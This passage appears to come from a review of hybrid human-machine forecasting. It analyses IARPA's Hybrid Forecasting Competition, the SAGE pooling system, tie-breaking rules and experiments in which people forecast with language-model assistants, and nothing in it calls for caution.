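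Suppose that each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. The rule gives the right answer if the first person and the machine are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. The total probability is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

If people are right 60% of the time and the machine 70%, the rule is right 69.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a majority vote of three people. The rule also needs fewer people per question, an average of 1.46 compared with 2.48 for the vote if the third voter answers only when the first two disagree.

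In this example the machine alone does slightly better than the rule. Rearranging the formula shows that the rule beats the machine only if *m* is below *h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), which is about 69% when *h* is 60%. The rule beats the majority vote only if *m* is above *h*. So when people are 60% accurate, the rule beats both only if the machine's accuracy is between 60% and about 69%. Berger and colleagues show that this range narrows, and can disappear, when people and machines make the same mistakes.

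They applied the rule to six existing datasets, two of which contain geopolitical forecasts. One has 52 questions from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with forecasts from 111 people recruited online and an ensemble of statistical time-series models as the machine. The other has 422 ForecastBench questions, with forecasts from 500 members of the public and from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four datasets cover skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. In all six, the rule was more accurate than the three-person vote, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the machine alone. It reduced the number of human judgments by 28% in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition data and by up to 44% elsewhere.

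Berger and colleagues argue that the rule is still useful where law or public trust requires a human to approve each decision. That argument is reasonable for medicine or the courts but weaker for forecasting, since most users want a probability. To apply the rule, the researchers converted each forecast to "yes" or "no", so a person who said 51% counted the same as one who said 95%.

The choice of machine also favoured the rule. For the competition data, the researchers used the ensemble that had performed best, and for ForecastBench they used the leading model as of March 2025, although the questions had resolved by January. An organisation using the rule live would have had to choose a machine before knowing which was best. The people in the data also didn't know that they were breaking a tie. The reanalysis can't show whether forecasters who knew that a colleague and a machine had reached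 opposite conclusions would look harder at the question or simply side with the machine.

In the ForecastBench data, Berger and colleagues used a version of Claude that had received the current human forecast for questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms. Its forecasts on those questions therefore already included some human judgment.

### Models that have already seen the price

Tiwari and colleagues asked the models for a second set of forecasts on the same 4,974 questions, this time showing them the existing forecast, such as the market price. The models' own scores improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, on a 0 to 1 scale where lower is better. But the models added less to a pool, where the gain from the best weight fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The average gap between their forecasts and the existing ones shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so they probably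 lost some of the disagreement that had made them useful.

The AIA Forecaster report contains a similar case. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from markets, the system scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097, on a 0 to 1 scale where lower is better. Pooling the two gave 0.079, worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues report elsewhere that the system scored 0.085 on these questions without the price and 0.075 with it. The matching 0.075 scores suggest that the pooled version had already seen the price. If so, adding the price again could hardly help, and the result is weak evidence that a strong model makes the price redundant.

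Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that ForecastBench's own test models scored much better when their instructions included the market price, but still worse than if they had submitted that price unchanged.

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024, with controls to keep later information from the AI system. These details come from *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result. *Not So Fast* reports that the AI system did about as well as the market, and that the newspaper concluded "it at least does not perform worse". *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) also reports that AI systems do not beat the market on rate decisions but are no worse.

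The system's written reasoning suggests that it did not do better because it relied on market prices. Its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting includes the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Its reasoning a week before the September 2025 meeting lists Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities, among its starting points. A system that starts from the market price and adjusts it slightly will usually match the market, whether or not it has forecasting skill of its own. The Financial Times concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

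According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI system. Before the September 2025 meeting, they held at a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% before moving up. When the Fed cut rates, the superforecasters scored 0 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, and a market price of 92% would have scored 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85, so one meeting cannot show whether certainty was justified. The longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times comparison in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than the futures market on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025.

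Even so, the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the 2026 test covers about 14 decisions, and market prices already pointed strongly to the outcome of many of them well before the meeting. The superforecasters made their forecasts at the time, while the newspaper reconstructed the AI system's afterwards. Good Judgment's account does not mention combining the two sets of forecasts. Someone who already buys the superforecasters' predictions would most need to know whether adding the AI system's forecasts improves them. Testing that would require an AI system that makes its own forecast before it uses market prices.

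## The US government's randomised trial of hybrid forecasting, 2018 to 2019

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) tested live how people respond to a machine's forecast, which a backtest cannot show. In two trials, in 2018 and 2019, hundreds of people forecast world events on websites that showed some of them a machine's forecast. Research teams combined the human and machine forecasts by formula. The machine forecasts came mostly from statistical models, because the programme came before the language models used in the backtests.

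### What IARPA asked for

Goldstein, who managed the programme, presented the plan to prospective bidders in *HFC Proposers' Day* (2016). The goal was to produce forecasts, within four years, that were substantially more accurate than those from the best methods in ACE, IARPA's earlier tournament for human crowds. Goldstein put ACE's Brier score at about 0.15. On the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better, a forecaster gets roughly that score by giving 72% to events that happen and 28% to events that don't. Goldstein's plan didn't include a percentage by which the new systems had to beat ACE's score.

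IARPA expected to ask 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. Teams would probably have to forecast at least 70% of them, and at least half of those in each subject. Goldstein wanted enough questions that teams would have to save human effort for those where it mattered most. In the official call for proposals, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)* (2016), IARPA sought methods that might "radically improve the accuracy and timeliness of geopolitical forecasts".

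IARPA also ruled out models that ran without people and simple averages of different forecasts. Pooling human forecasts by formula, as the ACE teams had done, did not count as hybrid either. Goldstein insisted on including people because the intelligence agencies would always keep an analyst involved.

Three teams won contracts in August 2017, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, led one, and Raytheon BBN Technologies, part of a defence contractor, led another. The University of Southern California (USC) led the third, with partners that included Stanford and Fordham. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tested the systems with Good Judgment and Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting websites. BBN's contract was worth $14.5 million,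 according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA selects Raytheon for predictive analytics competition*.

HFC barred every team from building models by hand for individual questions, as analysts had done in earlier comparisons of people and models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), by the USC team, describes the rule. Teams could fix bugs, but nobody could choose the data or the model for a particular question, or tune the model's settings. Software had to read each new question, find matching data and produce a forecast, sometimes with only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source. The ban made the test realistic for an agency with hundreds of questions to answer, but it also made the models weaker than ones a specialist might have built for each question.

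### The 2018 trial

The first trial ran from March to September 2018. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) analyses three months of it. Beger and Ward had built one team's automated forecasting module. The module matched a question's title to a known data source, such as oil production or exchange rates, and drew a chart of past values. It then fitted an ARIMA model, a standard method that projects a series from its recent values and errors, and converted the projection into a probability for each answer.

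The organisers divided volunteers into three groups. One saw only the question, another also saw the chart, and the third saw the question, the chart and the model's forecast. Volunteers were less active than hoped, so from May the organisers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned these workers to every group except the charts-only one, which spoiled the original comparison.

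Only about a third of the questions had suitable data. Of the 156 that Beger and Ward analysed, 49 had a machine forecast. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale.

| Forecasters | All 156 questions | The 49 questions with a machine forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, no chart | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers, chart | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, chart and machine forecast | 0.37 | 0.32 |
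| Paid workers, no chart | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Paid workers, chart and machine forecast | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Machine | – | 0.39 |

On the 49 questions the machine answered, the paid workers did as well as the machine, and the volunteers did better than both. Beger and Ward's overall averages, where lower is better, were 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the machine and 0.43 for paid workers. These averages make the machine look better than the paid workers because they include people's forecasts on the other questions, which people found harder.

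Beger and Ward estimated that seeing a chart slightly improved people's forecasts and that seeing a model's forecast slightly worsened them. Their calculation allowed for the type of question and for whether the forecaster was a volunteer, but not for other differences between the groups, which probably mattered. On the 101 questions without data, all the volunteers saw the same information, yet the group that saw machine forecasts on other questions scored 0.38, worse than the group without charts (0.31) and the charts-only group (0.26). The machine-forecast group's poor results therefore probably reflect who was in it. Beger and Ward also considered whether charts might teach people to think about past rates on every question. That would explain the charts-only group's lead on questions without charts, but volunteers in that group who forecast often did no better on such questions than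 those who forecast rarely.

People also seem to have ignored good machine forecasts. On the ten questions where the machine did best, its scores were 55% better than the average across the groups. Volunteers who could see its forecasts did 24% worse than that average, and volunteers with only a chart did 4% better. Both groups of volunteers were small, with 40 in one and 20 in the other.

The machine did best on counts that someone has to compile from records of individual events, such as deaths caused by the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. It scored 0.36 on those questions, compared with 0.50 for paid workers and 0.65 for volunteers. Few forecasters would have had the time or skill to compile such counts themselves. People did better on food prices, interest rates and oil production, where they could use news published since the last monthly figure. Each of these categories had two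 to seven questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### How far machine forecasts moved people

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, measured how much weight people gave to a machine forecast. They used unpaid volunteers on the USC team's website, assigned at random to see either a chart of past data or the same chart with an ARIMA forecast added. They assumed that a forecaster's final answer *y* is a weighted average of the forecaster's own prior belief *x* and the machine's forecast *m*:

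*y* = α*x* + (1 − α)*m*

This is the same pooling formula, with 1 − α as the weight on the second forecast, but here the person does the pooling. Nobody recorded what each forecaster believed before seeing the machine's forecast, so Abeliuk and colleagues used the charts-only group's forecasts as a stand-in. They then found the α that best explained the difference between the groups on each question.

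On average, people gave 86% of the weight to their own belief (α = 0.86) and 14% to the machine's forecast. Someone who thought an event was 60% likely and saw a machine forecast of 80% would answer about 63%. The machine's forecasts therefore could not have changed the typical person's accuracy much.

More skilled forecasters gave the machine more weight. Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on 126 separate questions that had no machine forecasts, then divided people into a better and a worse half. When the machine did not support the group's existing view, the better half kept about 85% of the weight on their own beliefs and the worse half about 93%, with the other factors in the analysis held constant. The better half also moved towards the machine more on questions where it was more accurate than most people. In the worse half, this tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance.

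People also gave the model's forecast more weight when it matched what they already thought. This confirmation bias was nearly twice as strong among the less skilled. It does little harm when the model is accurate, because a view that matches the forecast is then usually right, but when the model is poor it can make people more confident in a mistake.

The forecasters' caution about trusting the machine was mostly sensible. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated how accuracy would change if people trusted it more, and found that gains on questions with good models would roughly cancel out losses on questions with bad ones. To improve overall, people would have needed to know which models were good, so Abeliuk and colleagues suggest showing forecasters the machine's past record on similar questions.

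Seeing the same machine forecast also made people's answers more alike. The average variance of forecasts on a question fell from 0.073 to 0.052. On a question about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar, both groups started with similar forecasts. As the date approached, the charts-only group moved towards the right answer, while the group that saw the machine's forecast stayed closer to it. This is a drawback for a system that will later pool everyone's answers, because pooling benefits from disagreement.

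Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a high α could mean either that people distrusted the machine or that they were confident in their own view, and that they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

### The 2019 trial and the SAGE system

The second trial was larger and ran from April to November 2019. It had 398 questions on politics, conflict, disease, economics and science, a faster pace than the 350 to 500 a year that Goldstein had planned. One question in the competition was how much crude oil Venezuela would produce in a given month. Questions stayed open for an average of 87 days, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

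All the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk, where a recruitment firm chose people with experience of long studies. They earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes. The USC team randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three groups. The first group, of 190, saw charts of past data. The second, of 158, also saw an ARIMA forecast, and the third, of 199, could also change the model's settings or adjust its forecast. The charts and forecasts were available for 177 of the 398 questions. MITRE and its partners ran a separate control group of 538 people from the same pool on a different website without charts or models.

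The trial's main result is a comparison with a control group of paid online workers, who are easier to beat than superforecasters or a market. The control website also differed from the USC site in several ways, so a gap between the two cannot by itself show which feature caused it.

The USC team called its system SAGE, short for Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events. Each day it combined the forecasts on each open question into a single probability for each answer. It used only the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on each question and gave the older of these less weight. It gave more weight to people who had better records, who updated often in small steps, or who wrote longer explanations with more sources and figures. It then adjusted how extreme the result was. The best version made the pooled forecasts less extreme early in the season and slightly more extreme by the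 end.

SAGE then added the models, at first giving each a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. In most versions submitted in 2019, each model instead counted as a fixed number of average forecasters. In the best version, each counted as eight on questions with a time series and four on other questions, where the models were cruder.

The change matters most when few people have answered. Suppose forty average forecasters give an event 60% and the model gives it 80%. If the model counts as eight people, it has 8/48 of the weight and the pooled forecast is about 63%. If only four of them have answered, the model has 8/12 of the weight and the pooled forecast is about 73%. The rule is still a weighted average, close to the simple combinations that IARPA had wanted teams to go beyond.

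On questions with ordered answers, such as price ranges, forecasters got partial credit for near misses. The organisers split the options in two at each boundary between them, scored the forecast on each split and averaged the results. Suppose there are four ranges and a forecaster is certain of the second. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the score is 0.67 if the outcome falls in the third range and 1.33 if it falls in the fourth. The ordinary Brier score would be 2 in both cases. A question's final score was the average over every day it was open, so accurate early forecasts improved it.

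### The main result and where it came from

SAGE's best official version scored 0.3065 on the 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.3398 for the control group's best official version. The gap of 0.0333 is a 9.8% improvement, in line with the 10% gain that IARPA reports for the programme. It is small relative to the spread of scores, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.126. Benjamin and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. Each score is the best of many versions, identified after the outcomes were known. Teams could submit up to 40 official versions and 60 experimental ones. The gap between the best experimental versions was slightly smaller, with SAGE scoring 0.3052 and the control group 0.3325.

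Whether SAGE met Goldstein's original goal of beating ACE cannot be judged from the scores. Even the best control forecasts scored more than twice ACE's 0.15, but the forecasters and subjects were different, and nearly half of the 2019 questions had more than two possible answers. IARPA used the control group to try to recreate ACE's methods under the same conditions as the new systems.

To find out where SAGE's advantage came from, Benjamin and colleagues recomputed the forecasts afterwards, adding one part of the system at a time.

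| Version of the pool | Gain over the best control forecast (Brier, 0 to 2) | Share of the full gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, combined with SAGE's human pooling formula | 0.010 | about 31% |
| The same formula with SAGE's own forecasters added | 0.032 | about 97% |
| The same with machine forecasts added to the pool | 0.033 | 100% |

Nearly a third of the gain therefore came from a better formula for combining people's forecasts, which did not need machine forecasts and would have improved the control group's result too. Benjamin and colleagues found that the formula differed mainly in extremizing less, especially at the start of the season.

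Adding SAGE's forecasters produced about two-thirds of the gain, and this part of the gain is the hardest to interpret. SAGE's best version used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on 1,085 people while the control drew on 538. The extra people had also seen charts and, in two of the three groups, model forecasts. Some had taken a training course, and some had received personal recommendations about which questions to answer. Any of these differences could have improved the pooled forecast. Crowd size is probably not the whole explanation, because even with an error correlation as low as 0.2, going from 100 forecasters to 200 cuts the error variance of an average by only about 2%. Extra people would have mattered more in the first days of a question, when few had answered. The trial had no control group of 1,085 people, which would have shown how much of the gain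 came from crowd size alone.

Machine forecasts at the pooling stage accounted for the last 3% of the gap, or about 0.001. Their contribution was small partly because the crowd was large. The two groups together made about 153,000 forecasts, or 384 per question, and the formula would still be using about 150 of them by the end of an average question. A model that counted as eight people would then have had roughly 5% of the weight, or somewhat more because the formula discounted older human forecasts.

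The decomposition probably understates the value of the models because it adds them last, after forecasters who had seen the model's forecasts had already brought some of that information into the pool. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also analysed separately the questions for which their strongest model was available. On these questions, the pooled forecasts of people who could see model forecasts were 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding the models directly to the pool improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these steps was statistically significant on its own.

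A 6% gain from showing people a model is surprising because in 2018 people mostly ignored the machine forecasts, and those who saw them did slightly worse. Both results could hold if a minority of good forecasters used the models well, since SAGE's formula gave those people extra weight. Benjamin and colleagues found some evidence that this happened.

### Individual forecasters

The average person in the SAGE groups was slightly less accurate than the average person in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues standardised the Brier scores in the table for each question, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation worse than average.

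| Group | People | Mean score | Score that marks off the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no charts or models) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

Only skilled forecasters did better with model forecasts than their counterparts in the control group. The difference was largest on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618 and their counterparts scored −0.545 (lower is better). Benjamin and colleagues conclude that access to a model helps skilled forecasters but not average ones.

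This conclusion needs some caution because scores in the group with charts and model forecasts were the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 in the other groups. A wider spread makes the best quarter look better and the worst quarter look worse, even if the spread has nothing to do with skill. The finding is more believable because Abeliuk and colleagues, who measured skill on separate questions, also found that better forecasters made better use of the machine.

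The team had added adjustable models to counter "algorithm aversion", the tendency to lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Earlier experiments had suggested that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can alter its forecasts. In the trial, people rarely adjusted the models, and the group that could do so did not do well on questions with charts.

Training had a clearer effect. The team randomly assigned some forecasters to a course of about 30 minutes that used cartoon stories to teach probability, explain the models, and show how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained forecasters were more accurate afterwards (*d* = 0.56). This effect size is for individual forecasters, so it isn't comparable with the 0.126 for pooled forecasts, in which much of the individual error has already cancelled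 out.

### Live results and later simulations

Three of the trial's comparisons ran live: SAGE against the control group, the training course against the articles, and a recommender system against a standard list of questions. The recommender put questions that matched a person's interests and past accuracy at the top of their page. It needed about two months to learn people's preferences. Its users were then consistently more accurate than forecasters who saw the standard list. The difference was statistically significant and was up to 7% by the end of the trial.

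The claims about scale come from simulations that the team ran on the recorded forecasts. In one, they deleted a random share of the forecasters, recomputed the pool with and without the models, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell as the crowd shrank, but it fell less when the pool included the models. The weighting rule would lead one to expect this, since a model that counts as eight people matters more when fewer people are left. However, the remaining forecasters had worked on a busy site, which may make the result look better than it should.

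Another simulation tested whether fewer forecasts could achieve the same accuracy. A plain average of all the human forecasts scored 0.397 on the 0 to 2 scale. Each time a batch of questions resolved, the researchers dropped some of the worst-performing forecasters, which left 61% of the forecasts and improved the score to 0.376. When they also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions, they used 38% of the forecasts and scored 0.375. Dropping forecasts at random made the score slightly worse.

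These savings are less impressive than they look, because the simulation left out both the models and SAGE's pooling formula. That formula already gives poor forecasters little weight, so the improvement might mostly disappear in the full system. The simulation also removed forecasts only from crowded questions. In live use, the organisers would have to persuade the people who made those forecasts to answer less popular questions, where their forecasts might be worse.

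Benjamin and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as "consistent, but modest" and see the real advantage as being able to cover more questions with the same number of people. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than for the accuracy gains because it comes mainly from the simulations.

### What the team learned about models and data

The statistical models did well for software that had to work without help. On 153 questions, the two main models were more accurate than a simple average of the human forecasts, and slightly less accurate than the best weighted pool of people who had not seen model forecasts. Models and people often did well on different questions, as the scores of the best model and the best human pool had a correlation of only 0.3. This looks promising for a hybrid, but the team found no feature of a question that reliably showed in advance which would do better. Near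 the end of the trial, they had enough data to train a program to predict when the model would beat the human pool. It reached an AUC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

Simple models did best. The team considered 28 models and settled on the average of two, ARIMA and exponential smoothing (which projects a series by giving the most weight to its latest values). This pair clearly outperformed a neural network. Complex methods for pooling the forecasts also did worse than simple ones in most cases. They need many resolved questions to learn from, and there were few for the first several months. They also had to be retrained as new data sources arrived.

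Benjamin and colleagues would cover fewer questions if they ran the trial again. They tried to produce a model forecast for as many questions as possible, which led them to use data that didn't quite fit. Those forecasts were often extreme, and more of them turned out very badly than very well, which lowered average performance. A smaller set of carefully checked models would also have been easier to weight in the pool.

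The team traced most of the poor model forecasts to bad data. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, and OPEC, the oil producers' group, both revise past figures when they release new ones. Faults in the team's own software caused errors in the counts of violent events. The team found such errors hard to spot without rebuilding a series by hand from its source. Beger and Ward had seen the same problem in 2018. OPEC publishes its figures in PDF files that software could not easily read, so the module used another source. The resulting chart put Iraq's oil production in the wrong answer range. On that question, volunteers who saw the chart and the machine's forecast scored 0.45, volunteers without a chart scored 0.11, and charts-only volunteers, who saw the same wrong chart, scored 0.07. The 0.11 and 0.07 scores are based on only five forecasts each.

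Benjamin and colleagues point out that these results may not carry over to a more stable setting. An agency that forecasts the same few quantities every month could build and check a model for each one. The trial's rules prevented this. They also limited how far the team could reward accuracy, because an outside firm handled recruitment and prioritised keeping people in the study.

### The other teams and later programmes

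BBN's team gave forecasters optional tools that searched databases, tracked statistics relevant to a question, and sent an alert when a figure or the crowd's forecast changed. Juvina, Larue and colleagues (2020) report in *Task-offload Tools Improve Productivity and Performance in Geopolitical Forecasting* that the 319 people who used at least one of the tools made more forecasts, covered more subjects and were more accurate than the 519 who used none.

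The comparison does not show that the tools improved accuracy, because people chose whether to use them, and keen forecasters are more likely both to try new tools and to forecast well. Juvina and colleagues recognised this and compared two statistical models of cause and effect. The model that fitted slightly better assumed that using the tools encouraged people to do more work, which improved their forecasts. Such a model can show only that the data are consistent with that explanation. The experiment also had a control group without the tools, but its data were not yet available when they wrote the paper.

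HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017) describes a system called MATRICS, in which algorithms would take part alongside people as members of the same crowd. The researchers hoped to learn what made the top 2% of forecasters so accurate and use it to improve the other 98%. Huber, Johnson and colleagues presented the system at a conference in *MATRICS* (2019). IARPA's summary of the programme lists only BBN and USC as its main contractors. Mesch's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020), an article for USC's engineering school, calls those two the finalists and reports that SAGE was more accurate than two competing systems in 2019. IARPA planned four years of research, but the programme finished in May 2020 after nearly three.

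IARPA also opened the problem to outsiders in the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge of 2018. Contestants received the same questions and the same stream of human forecasts as the HFC teams, according to *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Prizes depended on accuracy and on how early the forecasts were right. A second challenge, run through the prize-contest site HeroX, offered up to $120,000 in bonuses, in tiers set by percentage improvement over a baseline. These contests tested only ways of pooling forecasts, because contestants worked from forecasts that people had already made.

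Some people still support having a human forecasting crowd inside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that the intelligence agencies build on ACE and HFC by pooling forecasts across agencies, which would quickly show where they agree and disagree.

In *Art of Novel Signals* (2026), DARPA, the US military's research agency, asks for forecasts of political and conflict events a few days ahead, with a precision of at least 80%. Precision usually means the share of predicted events that then happen. An earlier automated IARPA system, which forecast unrest in individual cities each day, had a precision of 70%, according to Goldstein's 2016 presentation. Precision does not measure how many events a system missed, and a system can raise it by predicting only the events it rates most likely. HFC's Brier scores covered every question, including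 those on which the models had little information, so results on the two measures would not be comparable.

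## Live experiments in which people forecast with a language model's help

In IARPA's trials, people gave a statistical model's forecast only about 14% of the weight and their own view the rest. Volunteers who doubted the forecast could not ask for the reasoning behind it. A language model can explain a forecast and respond to objections, which might help people use the forecast well or persuade them to accept a wrong one. A few experiments since 2023 have tested this on questions whose outcomes were not yet known.

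In 2023 language models were poor forecasters, so researchers asked whether people did better with a model than without one. The Forecasting Research Institute has since concluded that the best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, so organisations now also need to know whether people with a model do better than the model alone.

### A chat assistant for 991 people

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran the experiment in *AI-Augmented Predictions* on 21 November 2023. They recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed data from the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant at least once. Participants earned $5 and could win $100 for accurate forecasts.

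All six questions asked for either a value at the end of December or a total for the month. They covered a share index of US transport companies, migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the computing power of the Bitcoin network, commercial flights in operation, new AI papers, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of three chat assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The researchers instructed one of these to reason like a superforecaster, starting from how often similar things had happened and then adjusting for current circumstances, and the other to ignore such base rates and be overconfident. The control group's assistant ran on DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, and had instructions to give no forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo could not search the internet, and its training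 data ended in April 2023, so it could offer general knowledge but no recent news.

The table shows the average error in each group. The researchers measured the gap between each forecast and the outcome, limited the effect of extreme answers, and divided by the spread of the control group's errors to make the six questions comparable. These are not Brier scores, and the percentage gains cannot be compared with those from other studies.

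| Assistant | Average person, all six questions | Average person, without the Bitcoin question | Group median, all six questions | Group median, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

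The good assistant reduced the average person's error by 24% and the deliberately poor one by 28%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why a poor assistant helped

Much of the poor assistant's success came from the Bitcoin question. The network's computing power is a very large number, and many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer among people with the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher, which put it much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced the average error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers had not planned to drop the question, so this result is more tentative than the one that includes it.

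Even then, an assistant instructed to forecast badly helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many participants did not know the right order of magnitude. This assistant's own forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, yet the average error among its users was less than a tenth of the control group's. It made people less accurate only on the exchange rate question, where its own forecast was 70% too high and people could have looked up the current rate.

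If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that a language model helps people who know little about a subject. That is useful for a survey of the public but is weaker evidence about experienced forecasters. The researchers found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled participants, but they measured skill with only three short questions.

The poor assistant also improved individual forecasts while making the crowd's forecast worse. With the Bitcoin question excluded, it raised the error of the group's median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. Its own forecasts were too high on all six questions, so it tended to push everyone in the same direction, which taking the median cannot correct. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice also improved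 individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd.

Everyone in the experiment had a model to help them. The researchers gave the control group a weak one so that all participants would spend a similar amount of effort on the task. They acknowledge that their assistants could in principle have made people forecast worse than they would have with no assistant, though they think this unlikely.

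They also had both versions of GPT-4 Turbo forecast alone. The good assistant's forecasts were off by 4% to 55%, and the poor one's by 13% to 471%. The researchers did not score these forecasts on the same scale as people's, so the results do not show whether people improved on the assistant. They compare forecasting with chess, where a human partner helped for about ten years until computers became much stronger than people. They expect the benefit of a human partner in forecasting to disappear too if AI systems come to outperform people at most of the skills involved.

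### Teams on Polymarket

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people who used a language model with the model forecasting alone. The main study had 78 adults from Berkeley, California, slightly more than half of them students, in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI. The other 14 could each use one of four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, or a small version of Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. Each team discussed ten questions drawn at random from 30 live Polymarket contracts on economics, international relations and business, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Team members then entered their own forecasts. The models also forecast all 30 questions by themselves.

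Ming later sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, each adding to the other's reasoning.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |
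| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, slightly better than the 0.147 averaged by people without one. The Validators' scores varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance. The models' own forecasts would have scored 0.055, so people with a model got about an eighth of the improvement they could have had by submitting its forecasts unchanged.

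Ming argues against this kind of average because it hides three very different outcomes. But an organisation should expect the average result if it gives everyone a model and lets them decide how to use it. To do better, it would have to identify the Cyborgs in advance or teach other people to work as they did.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

Most people in this study would have done better by trusting the model more, though researchers often worry that people will trust machines too much. The Automators, who reportedly adopted the model's answers, scored 0.104, worse than the weakest of the four models working alone (0.071). They may have asked for forecasts in ways that produced worse answers, or changed the answers more than Ming's description suggests.

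The Validators did worst. Their score of 0.317 is worse than they would have got by always forecasting 50%, so they were often confident and wrong. A plausible reason is that they asked the model to support a view they already held and became more confident when it agreed. Abeliuk and colleagues found a similar confirmation bias in IARPA's trial.

Ming also gave thirty other people, in ten teams, a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share who became Cyborgs was 30%, compared with 21% in the main study, but each figure represents nine people, so the difference means little. People who would otherwise have copied a model's answers scored 0.149, about the same as people with no model. Stopping them from copying therefore made them less accurate, because the model forecast better than they did. Participants rated the questioning model one or two out of ten.

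The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* lists trust calibration, which means trusting a machine as much as its accuracy warrants, as a significant gap in the field. A forecaster who is much less accurate than the model would mostly accept its answers if their trust were well calibrated.

### Who worked well with a model

Ming gave participants tests of reasoning and personality before they made any forecasts. Among people who used a model, scores on the reasoning tests had almost no correlation with accuracy. Perspective-taking, the habit of considering how things look to other people, did predict accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score, on which lower is better, was −0.32. Curiosity and intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, also correlated with accuracy, but not to a statistically significant degree. All of these traits, including reasoning ability,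 predicted accuracy more strongly among people without a model.

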